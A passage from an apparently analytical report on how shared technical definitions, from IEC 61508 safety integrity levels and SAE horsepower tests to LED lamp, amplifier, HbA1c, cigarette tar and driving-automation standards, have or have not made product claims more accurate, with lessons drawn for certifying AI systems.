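| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour sounds negligible, but it adds up across many machines. If 1,000 units each perform a continuous SIL 3 function all year at the upper limit, the expected number of dangerous failures is:

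1,000 units × 8,760 hours × 10⁻⁷ per hour ≈ 0.9

Their owner should therefore expect about one dangerous failure a year. At the lower limit of the band, the figure would be about one every 11 years.

For a function that acts occasionally, the level depends on how often the danger arises and how often an accident can be tolerated. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every five years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 10,000 years. A shutdown system may then fail on no more than one in 2,000 of these pressure rises, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band.

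A brochure from the engineering company ABB lists three conditions for a SIL claim. The function must meet the target failure rate. Its hardware must have a suitable structure, which may mean backup parts that take over when one fails. The function must also have enough *systematic capability*, which concerns how well the engineers guarded against design mistakes. The requirements become stricter at higher levels, and suppliers must show that they manage functional safety throughout their work.

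"SIL 3" is therefore much harder to use loosely than "reliable", at least among specialists. An engineer can ask for the hazard analysis, the failure calculation and the design records. But the rating depends on someone first deciding how many explosions or injuries are tolerable, and two careful owners could disagree about that.

### Why a sensor can't be SIL 3 by itself

A SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a system or any of its parts, according to Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which also reproduces IEC text. This is because a function can depend on several parts. Shutting down the chemical tank, for example, requires a working pressure sensor, controller and valve.

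| Component | Chance of dangerous failure per demand |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Valve | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Whole function | about 12 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each component's figure is in the SIL 3 band, but the whole function's figure is in the SIL 2 band. The tank could explode about once in 4,200 years instead of the once in 10,000 years its owner asked for. The result could be worse if someone installed the valve incorrectly.

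A supplier can properly call a component "SIL 3 capable". Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that this sets the highest level anyone may claim for a function that uses the component. Engineers still have to show that the complete function reaches that level.

Sellers evidently blur this distinction. The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Salesperson's hymn sheet* (2017), a set of slides from a British industry group, tells sales staff "Products don't have SILs!!" It reminds them that the standard does not require product certificates, though buyers may think it does. The slides call a certificate without the report behind it "a waste of paper". The designer of a safety function needs that report, which gives the failure data, how the assessors obtained it, and the conditions under which it applies.

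The association has similar slides for buyers, and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists "SIL is a device characteristic" first among common misconceptions. Another IEC text, on Omron's site, answers a question about suppliers who quote a SIL for their products. These warnings are good evidence that the misuse is familiar in the industry, but none includes a count of the sellers who do it or a report of an accident it caused.

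Companies also attach the level to things other than products. ABB's *Functional Safety Management* advertises a SIL 3 "capable" management system. A specialist will probably understand that ABB's procedures suit projects with functions up to SIL 3. A less experienced buyer could think the phrase describes how rarely ABB's equipment fails, much as a hospital manager could misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The wording doesn't prove that ABB meant to deceive buyers.

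The next edition of the standard may help. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, it clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability engineers have achieved. Voting on Part 1 closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

### Random and systematic failures

The valve's failure rate comes from experience with many similar valves. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will weaken or a particular seal will crack, but the average rate over thousands of valves is fairly stable. Engineers call these random failures. A *systematic* failure has a definite cause in the design, the documentation or the way people use the system, and it happens whenever the right conditions arise. The referral software would shorten every letter over 4,000 characters until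 someone changed the code.

Spare copies protect well against random failures. If two valves each fail to close once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million attempts. But two copies of the referral software, given the same letter, would both cut it at the same character. As Avižienis and colleagues point out, identical copies do not protect against repeatable design faults, so engineers need versions that different teams designed separately. This is close to the 1834 advice about using different methods. Even then, both teams can leave out the same thing, for instance because their specification did not cover long letters.

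Failure rates also transfer poorly from one user of a program to another. If one letter in 10,000 is too long at the first hospital and one in 50 at the second, the same code will fail 200 times as often at the second. Valves also last longer in some places than others, but engineers usually know which conditions matter, such as heat or corrosion. With software, the condition that matters may be one nobody has thought of.

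IEC 61508 therefore deals with software largely by regulating how people develop it. The draft of the new software part (IEC, 2025) includes a mandatory guide to choosing techniques and measures. This is sensible, but it weakens the link between the term and the failure rate. Careful development should reduce faults, but it is very hard to show that a particular set of techniques keeps software below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

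Testing could supply that number in principle. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A company with 1,000 units in constant use would need almost three and a half years. Neither the software nor its conditions of use could change materially in that time, so a company that retrains its model every few months could never finish the test.

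Khlaaf argues that the methods engineers use for hardware failures suit machine learning even less than they suit ordinary software. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow. She points out that many harms from AI instead emerge from the behaviour of the whole system. Machine-learning models are also very large, and their behaviour can vary between runs. She recommends starting from methods that assess whole systems, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

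Machine learning also makes it harder to say what the fault is. When a model ranks a dry two-line letter about weight loss too low, there may be no wrong line of code. The cause could be the training examples, the choice of model or the hospital's request to rank letters by the urgency they express. The dependability taxonomy leaves room for judgement, because it defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. But two investigators could then blame different things and propose different repairs.

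Khlaaf's criticism is persuasive for failure rates of parts, but it isn't a reason to abandon statistics. The computers that run a model still fail randomly. The model's mistakes have systematic causes, but a hospital can estimate how often they occur in its letters by checking a random sample. That estimate is useful as long as the model and the mix of letters stay much the same.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

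Car makers had already met a related problem with cameras and radar. A camera facing a low sun may miss a pedestrian even though every part works as designed. Rabanser and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers such limitations and unsafe situations that designers have not foreseen. The standard extends the idea of safety beyond broken parts and faulty code, which is useful for AI models that work as built but still make mistakes.

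ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) places AI in road vehicles within the safety engineering of the whole vehicle and explains how to apply ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, when developing AI systems. Car engineers can therefore keep much of their existing vocabulary and add new terms where machine learning needs them.

Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) separates three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet. The referral system could involve all of them:

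- **AI inside a safety function:** a model reads every routine letter a second time and alerts a nurse if it finds signs of serious illness.
- **A conventional safety function around AI:** a simple program sends every letter that contains "coughing blood" to a nurse, whatever the model decides.
- **AI as a development tool:** a programmer uses a language model to write that simple program.

The ISO/IEC document is a technical report, so its guidance is voluntary. A newer series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, sets requirements on the same subject. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, says the first part covers the same three uses and works alongside existing functional-safety standards. The British standards body BSI says the series also includes details on machine learning and considers how security threats can affect safety. The IEC's 2004 guide, by contrast,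 excluded precautions against unauthorized people from the scope of IEC 61508.

A conventional safety function around the AI is probably the easiest of the three to support with evidence, because engineers can analyse and test a simple program thoroughly without having to explain the model. This approach works best when they can state the danger as a simple rule. A device that cuts the power above a set temperature can protect a motor from almost any mistake by an AI controller. The hospital's keyword program would catch "coughing blood" but miss "brings up red phlegm in the mornings", and a program that understood both might well need machine learning itself.

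## Where shared definitions made product claims more accurate

Metrologists and safety engineers agreed on their terms, but buyers benefit only if the claims they read become more accurate. The best evidence would be a product that stayed the same while the definition behind its advertising changed, and the 2006 Toyota Camry is very close to that.

### Engine power

Car makers in North America had advertised "SAE net" horsepower since 1971. The figure came from the J1349 test, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) introduced to replace the widely abused "gross" ratings. By 2004, J1349 also had loopholes. WardsAuto reported that a maker could test an engine without its power-steering pump, which uses a few horsepower in a real car, and that some ratings depended on ideal conditions drivers were unlikely to meet.

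SAE tightened the test in August 2004. The new version specified the fuel, the oil and the accessories that had to run, and it required makers to test an engine with the hardware it has in the vehicle. In March 2005, SAE finished a second standard, J2723, which requires an independent witness to watch the test. A maker that follows this procedure can call its engine's rating "SAE Certified".

Bunkley (2006), in *Toyota, Honda must fess up to less vroom*, gives many of the changes that followed.

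| Model | Old rating (hp) | New rating (hp) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry V6 | 210 | 190 | −9.5% |
| Toyota Highlander V6 | 230 | 215 | −6.5% |
| Honda Odyssey and Pilot | 255 | 244 | −4.3% |
| Lexus SC 430 | 300 | 288 | −4.0% |
| Honda CR-V and Element | 160 | 156 | −2.5% |
| Dodge Viper | 500 | 510 | +2.0% |

Bunkley calls the Camry's engine a 3.3-liter V6, but the one Toyota downgraded must be the 3-liter V6, because Consumer Reports lists the 2006 car with a 3-liter V6 at 190 horsepower and a 3.3-liter one at 210. *Engine ratings get a new equalizer* reports that neither the engine's specifications nor the car's performance had changed. The Auto Channel's *Toyota, Honda Roll Back SAE Horsepower Estimates* (2005) quotes a Toyota spokesman as saying "It's the same car" of the two model years.

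General Motors estimated that the engine in a new Cadillac, the STS-V, would produce 440 horsepower, and its first official rating was 469, according to Jalopnik's *Next Stop, Burnoutville*. Plungis's *Asians oversell horsepower* lists the two figures side by side as the 2005 and 2006 ratings, which makes the rating appear to have risen rather than fallen. The difference came from General Motors' low estimate, so it is no evidence about the old test.

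The Camry's new rating deserves more trust because it came from an engine set up much as the buyer would receive it, not because it is lower. The change also made comparisons fairer. A shopper comparing the V6 Camry with the 221-horsepower Ford Fusion would have seen a gap of 11 horsepower using Toyota's old figure and 31 using the new one.

American ratings hardly changed, but that may be because Detroit wrote its own practices into the standard, not because its earlier ratings were honest. David Lancaster, who chaired the SAE committee, worked for General Motors, and he told Bunkley that the new rules were "pretty much common practice" at the three big American makers. Autoblog made the same point at the time. Detroit's influence would help explain which companies' ratings fell, but a common test still gives buyers a basis for comparison that they lacked before.

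The figures also don't measure how much the industry as a whole had exaggerated, because Toyota and Honda retested everything they sold, while American makers mostly retested vehicles with new engines. A Nissan spokesman told WardsAuto, "We will not go back." Certification was voluntary, and Ford had no plans to pay for it. Its director of V-engine engineering saw "no value added", because customers would get the power Ford stated anyway.

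Carmakers had reasons to worry about inflated ratings. In 2004, Hyundai agreed to pay $30 million, or about $35 per owner, to settle a lawsuit covering 858,000 American owners after it overstated horsepower by as much as 10% for more than a decade. Ford and Mazda had offered compensation to buyers of two sports cars. The Camry's old rating was about 10% above its new one, yet an industry consultant expected no similar backlash against Toyota. The difference may be that the old test was loose enough to permit Toyota's figure.

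SAE also controls the use of the word "certified". Under SAE International's *Engine Power Test Code* (2021), certification is still voluntary, but anyone who advertises power as "Certified to SAE J1349" must follow the witnessed procedure. SAE sells the results for individual engines. For example, SAE International's *J1349 Certified Power Engine Data for GM L37* includes the testing location and the power at each engine speed. No organization has similar control over the term "certified robust" in AI.

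Some people kept using the old numbers. The owner of a Lexus SC 430, who ran a website for enthusiasts, told Bunkley that he would still say his car had 300 horsepower.

### LED lamps

The US Department of Energy worried that poor LED lamps would put shoppers off the technology, as early compact fluorescent lamps had. In 2006 it began buying LED products and having independent laboratories test them. The laboratories later used LM-79, a 2008 method from the Illuminating Engineering Society for measuring a complete lamp's light output, power use and color.

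The department also ran LED Lighting Facts, a voluntary label for manufacturers who agreed to test their products by industry standards and report the results. The FTC required a separate label that was also called Lighting Facts, so shoppers could see that name on two labels with different rules.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Summary of Results* (2009) covers tests of five LED downlights. The manufacturers' published figures were accurate for two of them and inaccurate for another two, one of which produced about 20% less light than its maker's figure implied. The fifth had no published figures. The published figures for two compact fluorescent downlights, which the department tested for comparison, were no more accurate. One had a published efficiency of 62% and a measured efficiency of 48%. Their makers had used an older method, relative photometry, so part of the problem was that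 two methods produced figures with the same name.

Three later studies covered lamps from ordinary shops and websites.

| Bought in | Lamps | Missed the maker's stated performance | Missed a claim to match an ordinary bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 33 | 4 of 29 for light output; 10 of 30 for color temperature | 11 of 11 |
| 2011 | 38 | 45% were more than 10% off on at least one measure | – |
| 2013 | 46 | 20% | 43% |

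The U.S. Department of Energy's *Retail Lamps Study 3* (2014) concludes that claims had become more accurate since 2011 but remained a concern. One lamp bought in 2013 gave less than half the light its maker claimed. The fall from 45% to 20% reflects small counts, about 17 lamps in one study and 9 in the other. The department had also switched from choosing lamps more or less at random to looking for the brightest ones on sale in 2013, and it warned readers to be careful with comparisons.

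Better technology explains some of the improvement. The average LED product in the department's tests produced twice as much light per watt in 2009 as in 2007, and the best lamp improved from 71 lumens per watt in 2011 to 105 in 2013. The claim "replaces a 60-watt bulb" can become true because the lamp gets brighter, even if the company is as careless with its claims as before. This explanation works less well for stated light output, because the maker of a dim lamp can always print the correct figure, such as "160 lumens".

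The U.S. Department of Energy's *CALiPER Special Summary Report* (2011) found that 25 of the 29 lamps from 2010 with a stated number of lumens met or exceeded it, but all 11 claims to match an ordinary bulb were wrong. One lamp claimed to equal a 40-watt bulb, which typically gives 450 lumens, but produced only 160. Both kinds of claim came from the same industry, in the same shops and the same year, so a general difference in honesty or skill can't easily explain the gap. Makers had a standard method for measuring lumens, while "equivalent to 40 watts" was much looser and probably more tempting to claim, because shoppers understood it.

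The label also looks effective at first. All five lamps with the department's Lighting Facts label met their makers' ratings when new, and four still did after 1,000 hours. If those five were among the 29 lamps with a stated light output, then 20 of the 24 unlabeled ones met theirs. But if the label made no difference and the four failures fell at random among the 29 lamps, all five labeled lamps would still pass about 45% of the time:

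(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25) ≈ 0.45

The same calculation for color temperature, where 10 of 30 lamps missed their rating, gives about 11%. Neither result is strong evidence for the label.

Self-selection makes the evidence weaker still. Three of the five labeled lamps came from one manufacturer, whose only unlabeled lamp earned the same overall assessment as two of its labeled ones. Four of the five came from a single retailer, which seemed to screen what it sold. Good companies may have been more willing to apply for the label. If so, the label would help shoppers decide which companies to trust, but that would not mean it had made any company's claims more accurate.

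The department's anonymous buying may have mattered too. In 2009 it had trouble getting one model of tube lamp this way, so it bought a pair that the manufacturer knew were for testing, and later obtained another pair anonymously. In a ceiling fixture, the first pair produced 1,802 lumens and the second 1,674, or 7% less. Two pairs are too few to show that the manufacturer picked good samples, but an assessor who tests an AI model should still find out whether customers get the same version.

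### Amplifier power

In the early 1970s, American advertisements for home amplifiers gave power in watts, a precisely defined unit, but the figures were nearly useless. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024), makers tested under such different conditions that the same product could earn very different ratings. The industry had been failing to agree on a meaningful standard since the mid-1950s. To get a realistic figure from one popular measure, "music power", a buyer had to deduct 10% to 25% and then halve the result, so an amplifier rated at 100 watts of music power delivered about 37.5 to 45 watts.

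In 1974 the FTC issued a rule requiring sellers who advertised an amplifier's power to measure it with a standard test. The test had to take place in still air at 77°F (25°C) or warmer, which stopped makers from cooling an amplifier to get more power from it than it could sustain in a living room. But the rule let makers choose three other test conditions that greatly affect the result.

| Condition | Effect on the rating | Example |
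|---|---|---|
| Load impedance, the electrical load that the speaker presents | A lower impedance gives more watts | One amplifier produces 550 watts at 2 ohms, 350 at 4 and 215 at 8 |
| Range of frequencies | A weak amplifier may be powerful at some pitches only | A test at 1 kHz, roughly a trumpet note, does not reveal weak bass |
| Permitted distortion | Driving the amplifier harder gives more watts and worse sound | One amplifier produces 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 at 5% |

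Sellers had to disclose the values they chose. In 2000, the FTC dropped that requirement for media advertising but kept it for product brochures and specification sheets. FTC staff later reviewed products on sale and found dozens of cases of the same equipment with significantly different power claims. They used the manufacturers' specification sheets to confirm that different test conditions were the cause.

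The agency concluded that disclosing the conditions was unlikely to prevent deception, because the average buyer can't convert a rating at 4 ohms and 1 kHz into one at 8 ohms across the full frequency range. The same problem may arise in AI, where a common remedy for a vague claim is to publish how the company tested it.

Since August 12, 2024, the FTC has fixed all three conditions at 8 ohms, 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and no more than 1% distortion and noise. It first proposed a limit of 0.1%, but commenters pointed out that many vacuum-tube amplifiers, which some listeners like, would then not qualify for any rating. Sellers must label the result "FTC Power Output Rating". They may add other ratings in less prominent type, each with a statement that the maker did not test it under the FTC standard.

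It is hard to say how much good the 1974 rule did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called it valuable to consumers and firms in *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (1998). When the agency asked again in 2020, all but one of the 550 commenters who gave relevant replies supported keeping the rule. The FTC did not back these opinions with a comparison of advertised and measured watts before and after 1974. The rule probably ended the worst exaggerations, since a maker could no longer use music power as its main rating, but the staff's findings show that plenty of room for exaggeration remained.

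The amended rule is meant to let shoppers compare amplifiers directly, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *FTC Issues Final Amendments to Amplifier Rule* (2024). Makers soon disagreed with the agency about which products the rule covers. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, petitioned the FTC to clarify or amend it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024) supported the association's request to limit the rule to products made after the effective date, and complained that the FTC had announced by email that older ones were included. FTC staff could measure the amendment's effect with little effort by repeating their check of online advertisements.

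### A blood test for diabetes

Medical laboratories have much better before-and-after figures. HbA1c, the share of a person's hemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In 1993, a nine-year American trial, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, showed that patients with higher HbA1c had a greater risk of complications, which can include blindness and kidney failure. Doctors could now set treatment targets, but only if a result of 7% from their own laboratory meant the same as it did in the trial.

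Laboratories testing for glycated hemoglobin often did not measure the same quantity. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (1991) sorts them by whether they measured HbA1, HbA1c or total glycated hemoglobin, and describes the variation within and between types of method as "very great". In 1993, only half of surveyed laboratories reported their results as HbA1c or an equivalent. By the end of 2002, 98% did, according to *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization* (Little, 2003).

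Besides agreeing on the quantity, laboratories needed their different methods to give matching results, and NGSP's *Background* describes how this was done. NGSP, originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, began in 1996 and used the trial's laboratory method as its reference. A network of reference laboratories maintains that method and helps manufacturers adjust their equipment to match it. NGSP then certifies the methods that agree closely enough. Earlier researchers had sent every laboratory the same calibration material, but this failed for some methods because processed material can behave differently from a patient's blood. The program therefore checks agreement on fresh samples.

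The College of American Pathologists also sends fresh blood to thousands of laboratories and compares their measurements. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) gives the results since 2010. The main measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| | 2010 | 2026 (first two surveys) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation across all laboratories | 3.5–4.2% | 2.5–3.0% |
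| Average result for a sample near 6.3% | 6.37% | 6.33% |
| Standard deviation for that sample | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Laboratories that would measure 6.5% or more | about 29% | about 14% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes the results follow a normal curve. It matters because doctors generally diagnose diabetes at 6.5%. A patient just below that threshold had slightly more than a one-in-four chance of testing above it in 2010, depending on the laboratory, and about a one-in-seven chance in 2026. The improvement since the early 1990s must be larger, because the program had been running for 14 years by 2010.

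Better instruments could have produced the same trend without any program. German data provide slight evidence against this explanation. *Quality assessment of glucose measurement with regard to epidemiology and clinical management* followed laboratories for 13 years and found that HbA1c results moved closer together for the two most common types of method, while blood glucose results did not. If laboratories had become better at everything, glucose results should have improved too. But glucose samples are unstable, so the organizers often have to send processed ones, which may have hidden some progress.

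Some variation remains. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* describes a European trial with 2,166 laboratories in which results were close to the target overall but differed between laboratories. In Britain, *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials* compared results from local laboratories with those from a central one. The averages were similar, but results for individual samples differed enough that a doctor might sometimes have treated the patient differently.

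Rohlfing cautions that NGSP certifies a method at the manufacturer's site, using one instrument and one batch of chemicals under optimal conditions, whereas ordinary laboratories use many instruments and batches. In the second survey of 2026, 205 laboratories used a method that read 0.47 percentage points too high on a sample with a true value of 9.71%. Rohlfing advises laboratories to look at a method's survey results over time as well as its certificate.

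All this is evidence of better agreement, not of more honest claims. A laboratory gains nothing by overstating a patient's HbA1c, so there was little dishonesty to remove. Horsepower is a closer parallel to AI advertising because the company that measures it also profits from a higher figure.

Laboratories can also agree with one another and still be wrong. If the trial's method read slightly high, every laboratory that matches it now reads slightly high as well. Doctors can still use these results because the figures linking HbA1c to complications came from the same method. The laboratories that tested the referral model have no such figures linking their scores to patient outcomes.

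### What the cases have in common

| Case | Test | Outside check | Penalty or reward | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power | SAE's J1349, with tighter conditions from 2004 | A witness, for makers who want to say "certified" | Lawsuits over inflated ratings; buyers who compare brochures | Good for the engines that makers retested |
| LED lamps | LM-79 | Anonymous purchases and independent laboratories | Public test reports; screening by some retailers | Moderate, with other likely causes |
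| Amplifiers | FTC conditions, with three left open until 2024 | Makers do their own tests | FTC enforcement | Weak |
| HbA1c | Comparison with a reference method | Certification of methods and regular surveys | Accreditation; doctors' groups recommend certified methods | Strong for agreement |

Four cases can't prove that each of these ingredients is necessary, especially since people remember them partly because something improved. Each case also concerns a quantity that experts already knew how to measure, and defining a term like horsepower didn't require them to debate whether it should include a value such as fairness.

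Even so, a shared definition wasn't enough. Sellers had agreed on what a watt is long before 1974, and car makers had shared the term "SAE net" for more than 30 years before the Camry's rating fell by 20 horsepower. More complete tests changed the numbers. These tests were also closer to ordinary use, with the power-steering pump attached, fresh blood in the tube, and lamps straight from the shop. The FTC notes that identical test conditions for amplifiers are of little use to consumers if they differ too much from conditions at home.

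Independent checking helps only once the test itself has no loopholes. An amplifier maker who advertised 550 watts at 2 ohms may have measured it perfectly, in which case a witness would have confirmed the figure. After SAE closed the loopholes in its horsepower test, Lancaster's next worry was "how do you get people to adhere to the test?" An independent witness could solve that problem if makers agreed to have one.

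Companies and laboratories took part for different reasons. The amplifier rule was legally binding. US regulators did not initially cover HbA1c under the 1988 law on clinical laboratories, as Genzen notes, so much of the early pressure came from within medicine. Manufacturers wanted certificates because doctors' organizations recommended certified methods, and laboratories had to pass surveys. For LED lamps, retailers could do some of a regulator's work by refusing bad products. Some companies see little benefit in taking part. Ford saw no reason to pay a witness to confirm its horsepower figures because it thought its customers already trusted them.

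## Where shared definitions failed to stop misleading claims

A shared definition can fail buyers by standardizing a measurement that has little to do with what they care about, as happened with American cigarettes. It can also fail them because only specialists use it while sellers use other words, as with Tesla's driver-assistance software, or because only some of the people who use the term adopt the definition, as with computer hard drives.

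### Cigarette tar

In 1966 the FTC told cigarette makers that they could generally advertise tar and nicotine figures if they came from the Cambridge Filter Method. The agency's own laboratory began testing brands in 1967. A machine drew a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length (FTC notice, Federal Register, 2008). Cigarette makers therefore had a test with fixed conditions, which amplifier makers lacked.

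The FTC knew that people did not smoke the way the test machine did. No test at the time could imitate human smoking, and the agency mainly wanted figures that shoppers could compare. Most public health officials then believed that less tar meant a lower risk of lung cancer, so a standard figure seemed useful for people who would smoke anyway.

But smokers want a certain dose of nicotine, and those who switch to a lower-rated cigarette tend to take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get it. Changes in cigarette design made this easier, as the FTC noted in 2008. Many low-tar cigarettes have tiny holes in the filter that dilute the smoke with air. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers.

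Suppose a regular cigarette is rated at 15 mg of tar and a light one at 8 mg. A smoker who draws as much smoke as the testing machine gets 15 mg from the regular cigarette. If that smoker switches to the light one and draws twice as much smoke, they get about 16 mg. The ratings were too low, and they also failed as a comparison between brands, because people drew a larger extra share of smoke from the low-rated ones. Had the extra share been the same for every brand, the ratings would still have ranked them correctly.

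Machine-measured tar in cigarettes fell sharply over the years, but in 2001 a panel of scientists convened for the US government found no sign that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

Cigarette companies used words such as "light" and "ultra low" for ranges of machine-measured tar. The FTC had never defined these words or approved their use, and its 1966 guidance did not protect claims about health. But a smoker could easily take "light" as a health claim, and advertisements that gave the tar figure "per FTC Method" made the government seem to support that claim. Philip Morris told the Supreme Court in 2008 that the FTC had required the figures and authorized the words. FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz said this was wrong. At the time, the agency was publishing a consumer alert that warned smokers not to trust the figures.

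When the FTC proposed withdrawing its guidance, 27 of the 36 commenters agreed and seven objected, including the four largest American cigarette makers. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", in which each company would choose whichever test made its cigarettes look best. The worry was reasonable, since amplifier makers had done much the same with wattage ratings. But a common test is only worth protecting if buyers can learn something from its results, and by then scientists agreed that smokers could learn little from these, even about how much they would inhale from one cigarette compared with another. Lorillard suggested adding a disclaimer such as "results may vary". The FTC doubted that disclaimers would be enough and withdrew the guidance in November 2008.

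Companies could still publish machine figures, provided the figures were not misleading. The FTC also declined to ban "light", partly because a federal judge had already banned it in a racketeering case then under appeal. In 2009, Congress passed a law banning "light", "low" and "mild" on cigarettes from June 2010, unless the Food and Drug Administration approved the claim.

The test was only partly to blame. In the racketeering case, the judge found that the companies had promoted light cigarettes as less harmful while recognizing internally that they were not. They also hid from regulators much of what they knew about compensation. Still, the test helped them because they could use a genuine measurement to support a false impression. Defining "tar" more carefully would have changed nothing, since everyone already knew what tar was.

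An AI certificate could fail this way if people used the product differently from how the laboratory tested it. Suppose a laboratory asks a chatbot 1,000 dangerous questions, once each, and it answers 5% of them. A user who gets a refusal may reword the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5% figure on the certificate could be correct and still mislead a school deciding whether to give the chatbot to teenagers. Knowing how often real users try again would help, but the laboratory could learn this only by studying them.

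### Levels of driving automation

SAE, the engineering society behind the horsepower test, has published J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation, since 2014. It sorts a car's features into six levels by how the system and the person share the driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
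| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A person using a level 2 system is still driving, even if the car steers itself for an hour without a mistake. The levels describe how the designers divided the work between the driver and the car, so a higher number doesn't mean the car drives more safely.

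Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with steering that keeps the car in its lane. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla describes Autopilot as level 2. Engineers, regulators and the company therefore agreed on what the product was, but shoppers saw the name "Autopilot" rather than the level.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, studied what drivers infer from such names. In 2018 its researchers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked which activities would be safe while a system was operating. *What's in a name?* (2020) reports that each person heard two of five names, chosen at random. All five belonged to level 2 systems. The interviewers gave each system's name but not its manufacturer, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*.

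| Name | Share who thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% |

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 6% of respondents thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

About 800 people heard each name, so chance could explain a gap of around 5 percentage points between two names, but not the 15 points between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist. The answers were also nearly the reverse of how the systems were meant to be used. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019) reports that Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-off driving on certain highways, with a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, whereas Tesla's manual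 called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature".

Most survey respondents had probably never driven a Tesla, and owners see warnings that a telephone interviewer doesn't read out. Some respondents may have remembered news stories about Autopilot, so the name alone may not explain their answers. Tesla disputed the findings and said its own research had found otherwise, according to Digital Trends. IIHS pointed to fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Those crashes show that people relied on the system too much, but not that its name was the reason.

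### The California case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, began formal proceedings against Tesla in July 2022. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) objects to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also told buyers on the website that they could step out at their destination and the car would park itself.

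Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the names and claims, and so did not remedy them.

Tesla offered several defenses:

- **Disclosure:** nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they did not make the car autonomous, according to a court filing quoted by Petrow-Cohen (2026), in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*.
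- **Future ability:** "capability" referred to what the car would be able to do later, an argument covered in Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).
- **Official silence:** the state had let Tesla use the names for years, which amounted to implicit approval, according to WardsAuto. Tesla also argued that a ban would violate its right to free speech.
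- **No proof of confusion:** the DMV presented no consumers who said the names had misled them, as KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV that November. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, the judge wrote that "Autopilot" follows "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

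The name "Autopilot" can reasonably be defended, because pilots remain responsible for an aircraft while its autopilot is on, and a buyer who knows this could understand the name correctly. "Full Self-Driving" is much harder to reconcile with a car whose driver must supervise it at all times, and the word "capability" helps only if buyers understand it as a promise about the future.

Tesla's point about proof is its strongest, since a telephone survey of the general public doesn't establish what a customer believes after reading the disclosures. But a poll presented by Tesla's own expert weakened that point. According to Electrek, which is openly critical of the company, the poll found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Official silence is a weaker defense, because a regulator's delay in objecting may justify a lighter penalty but doesn't make the names more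 accurate.

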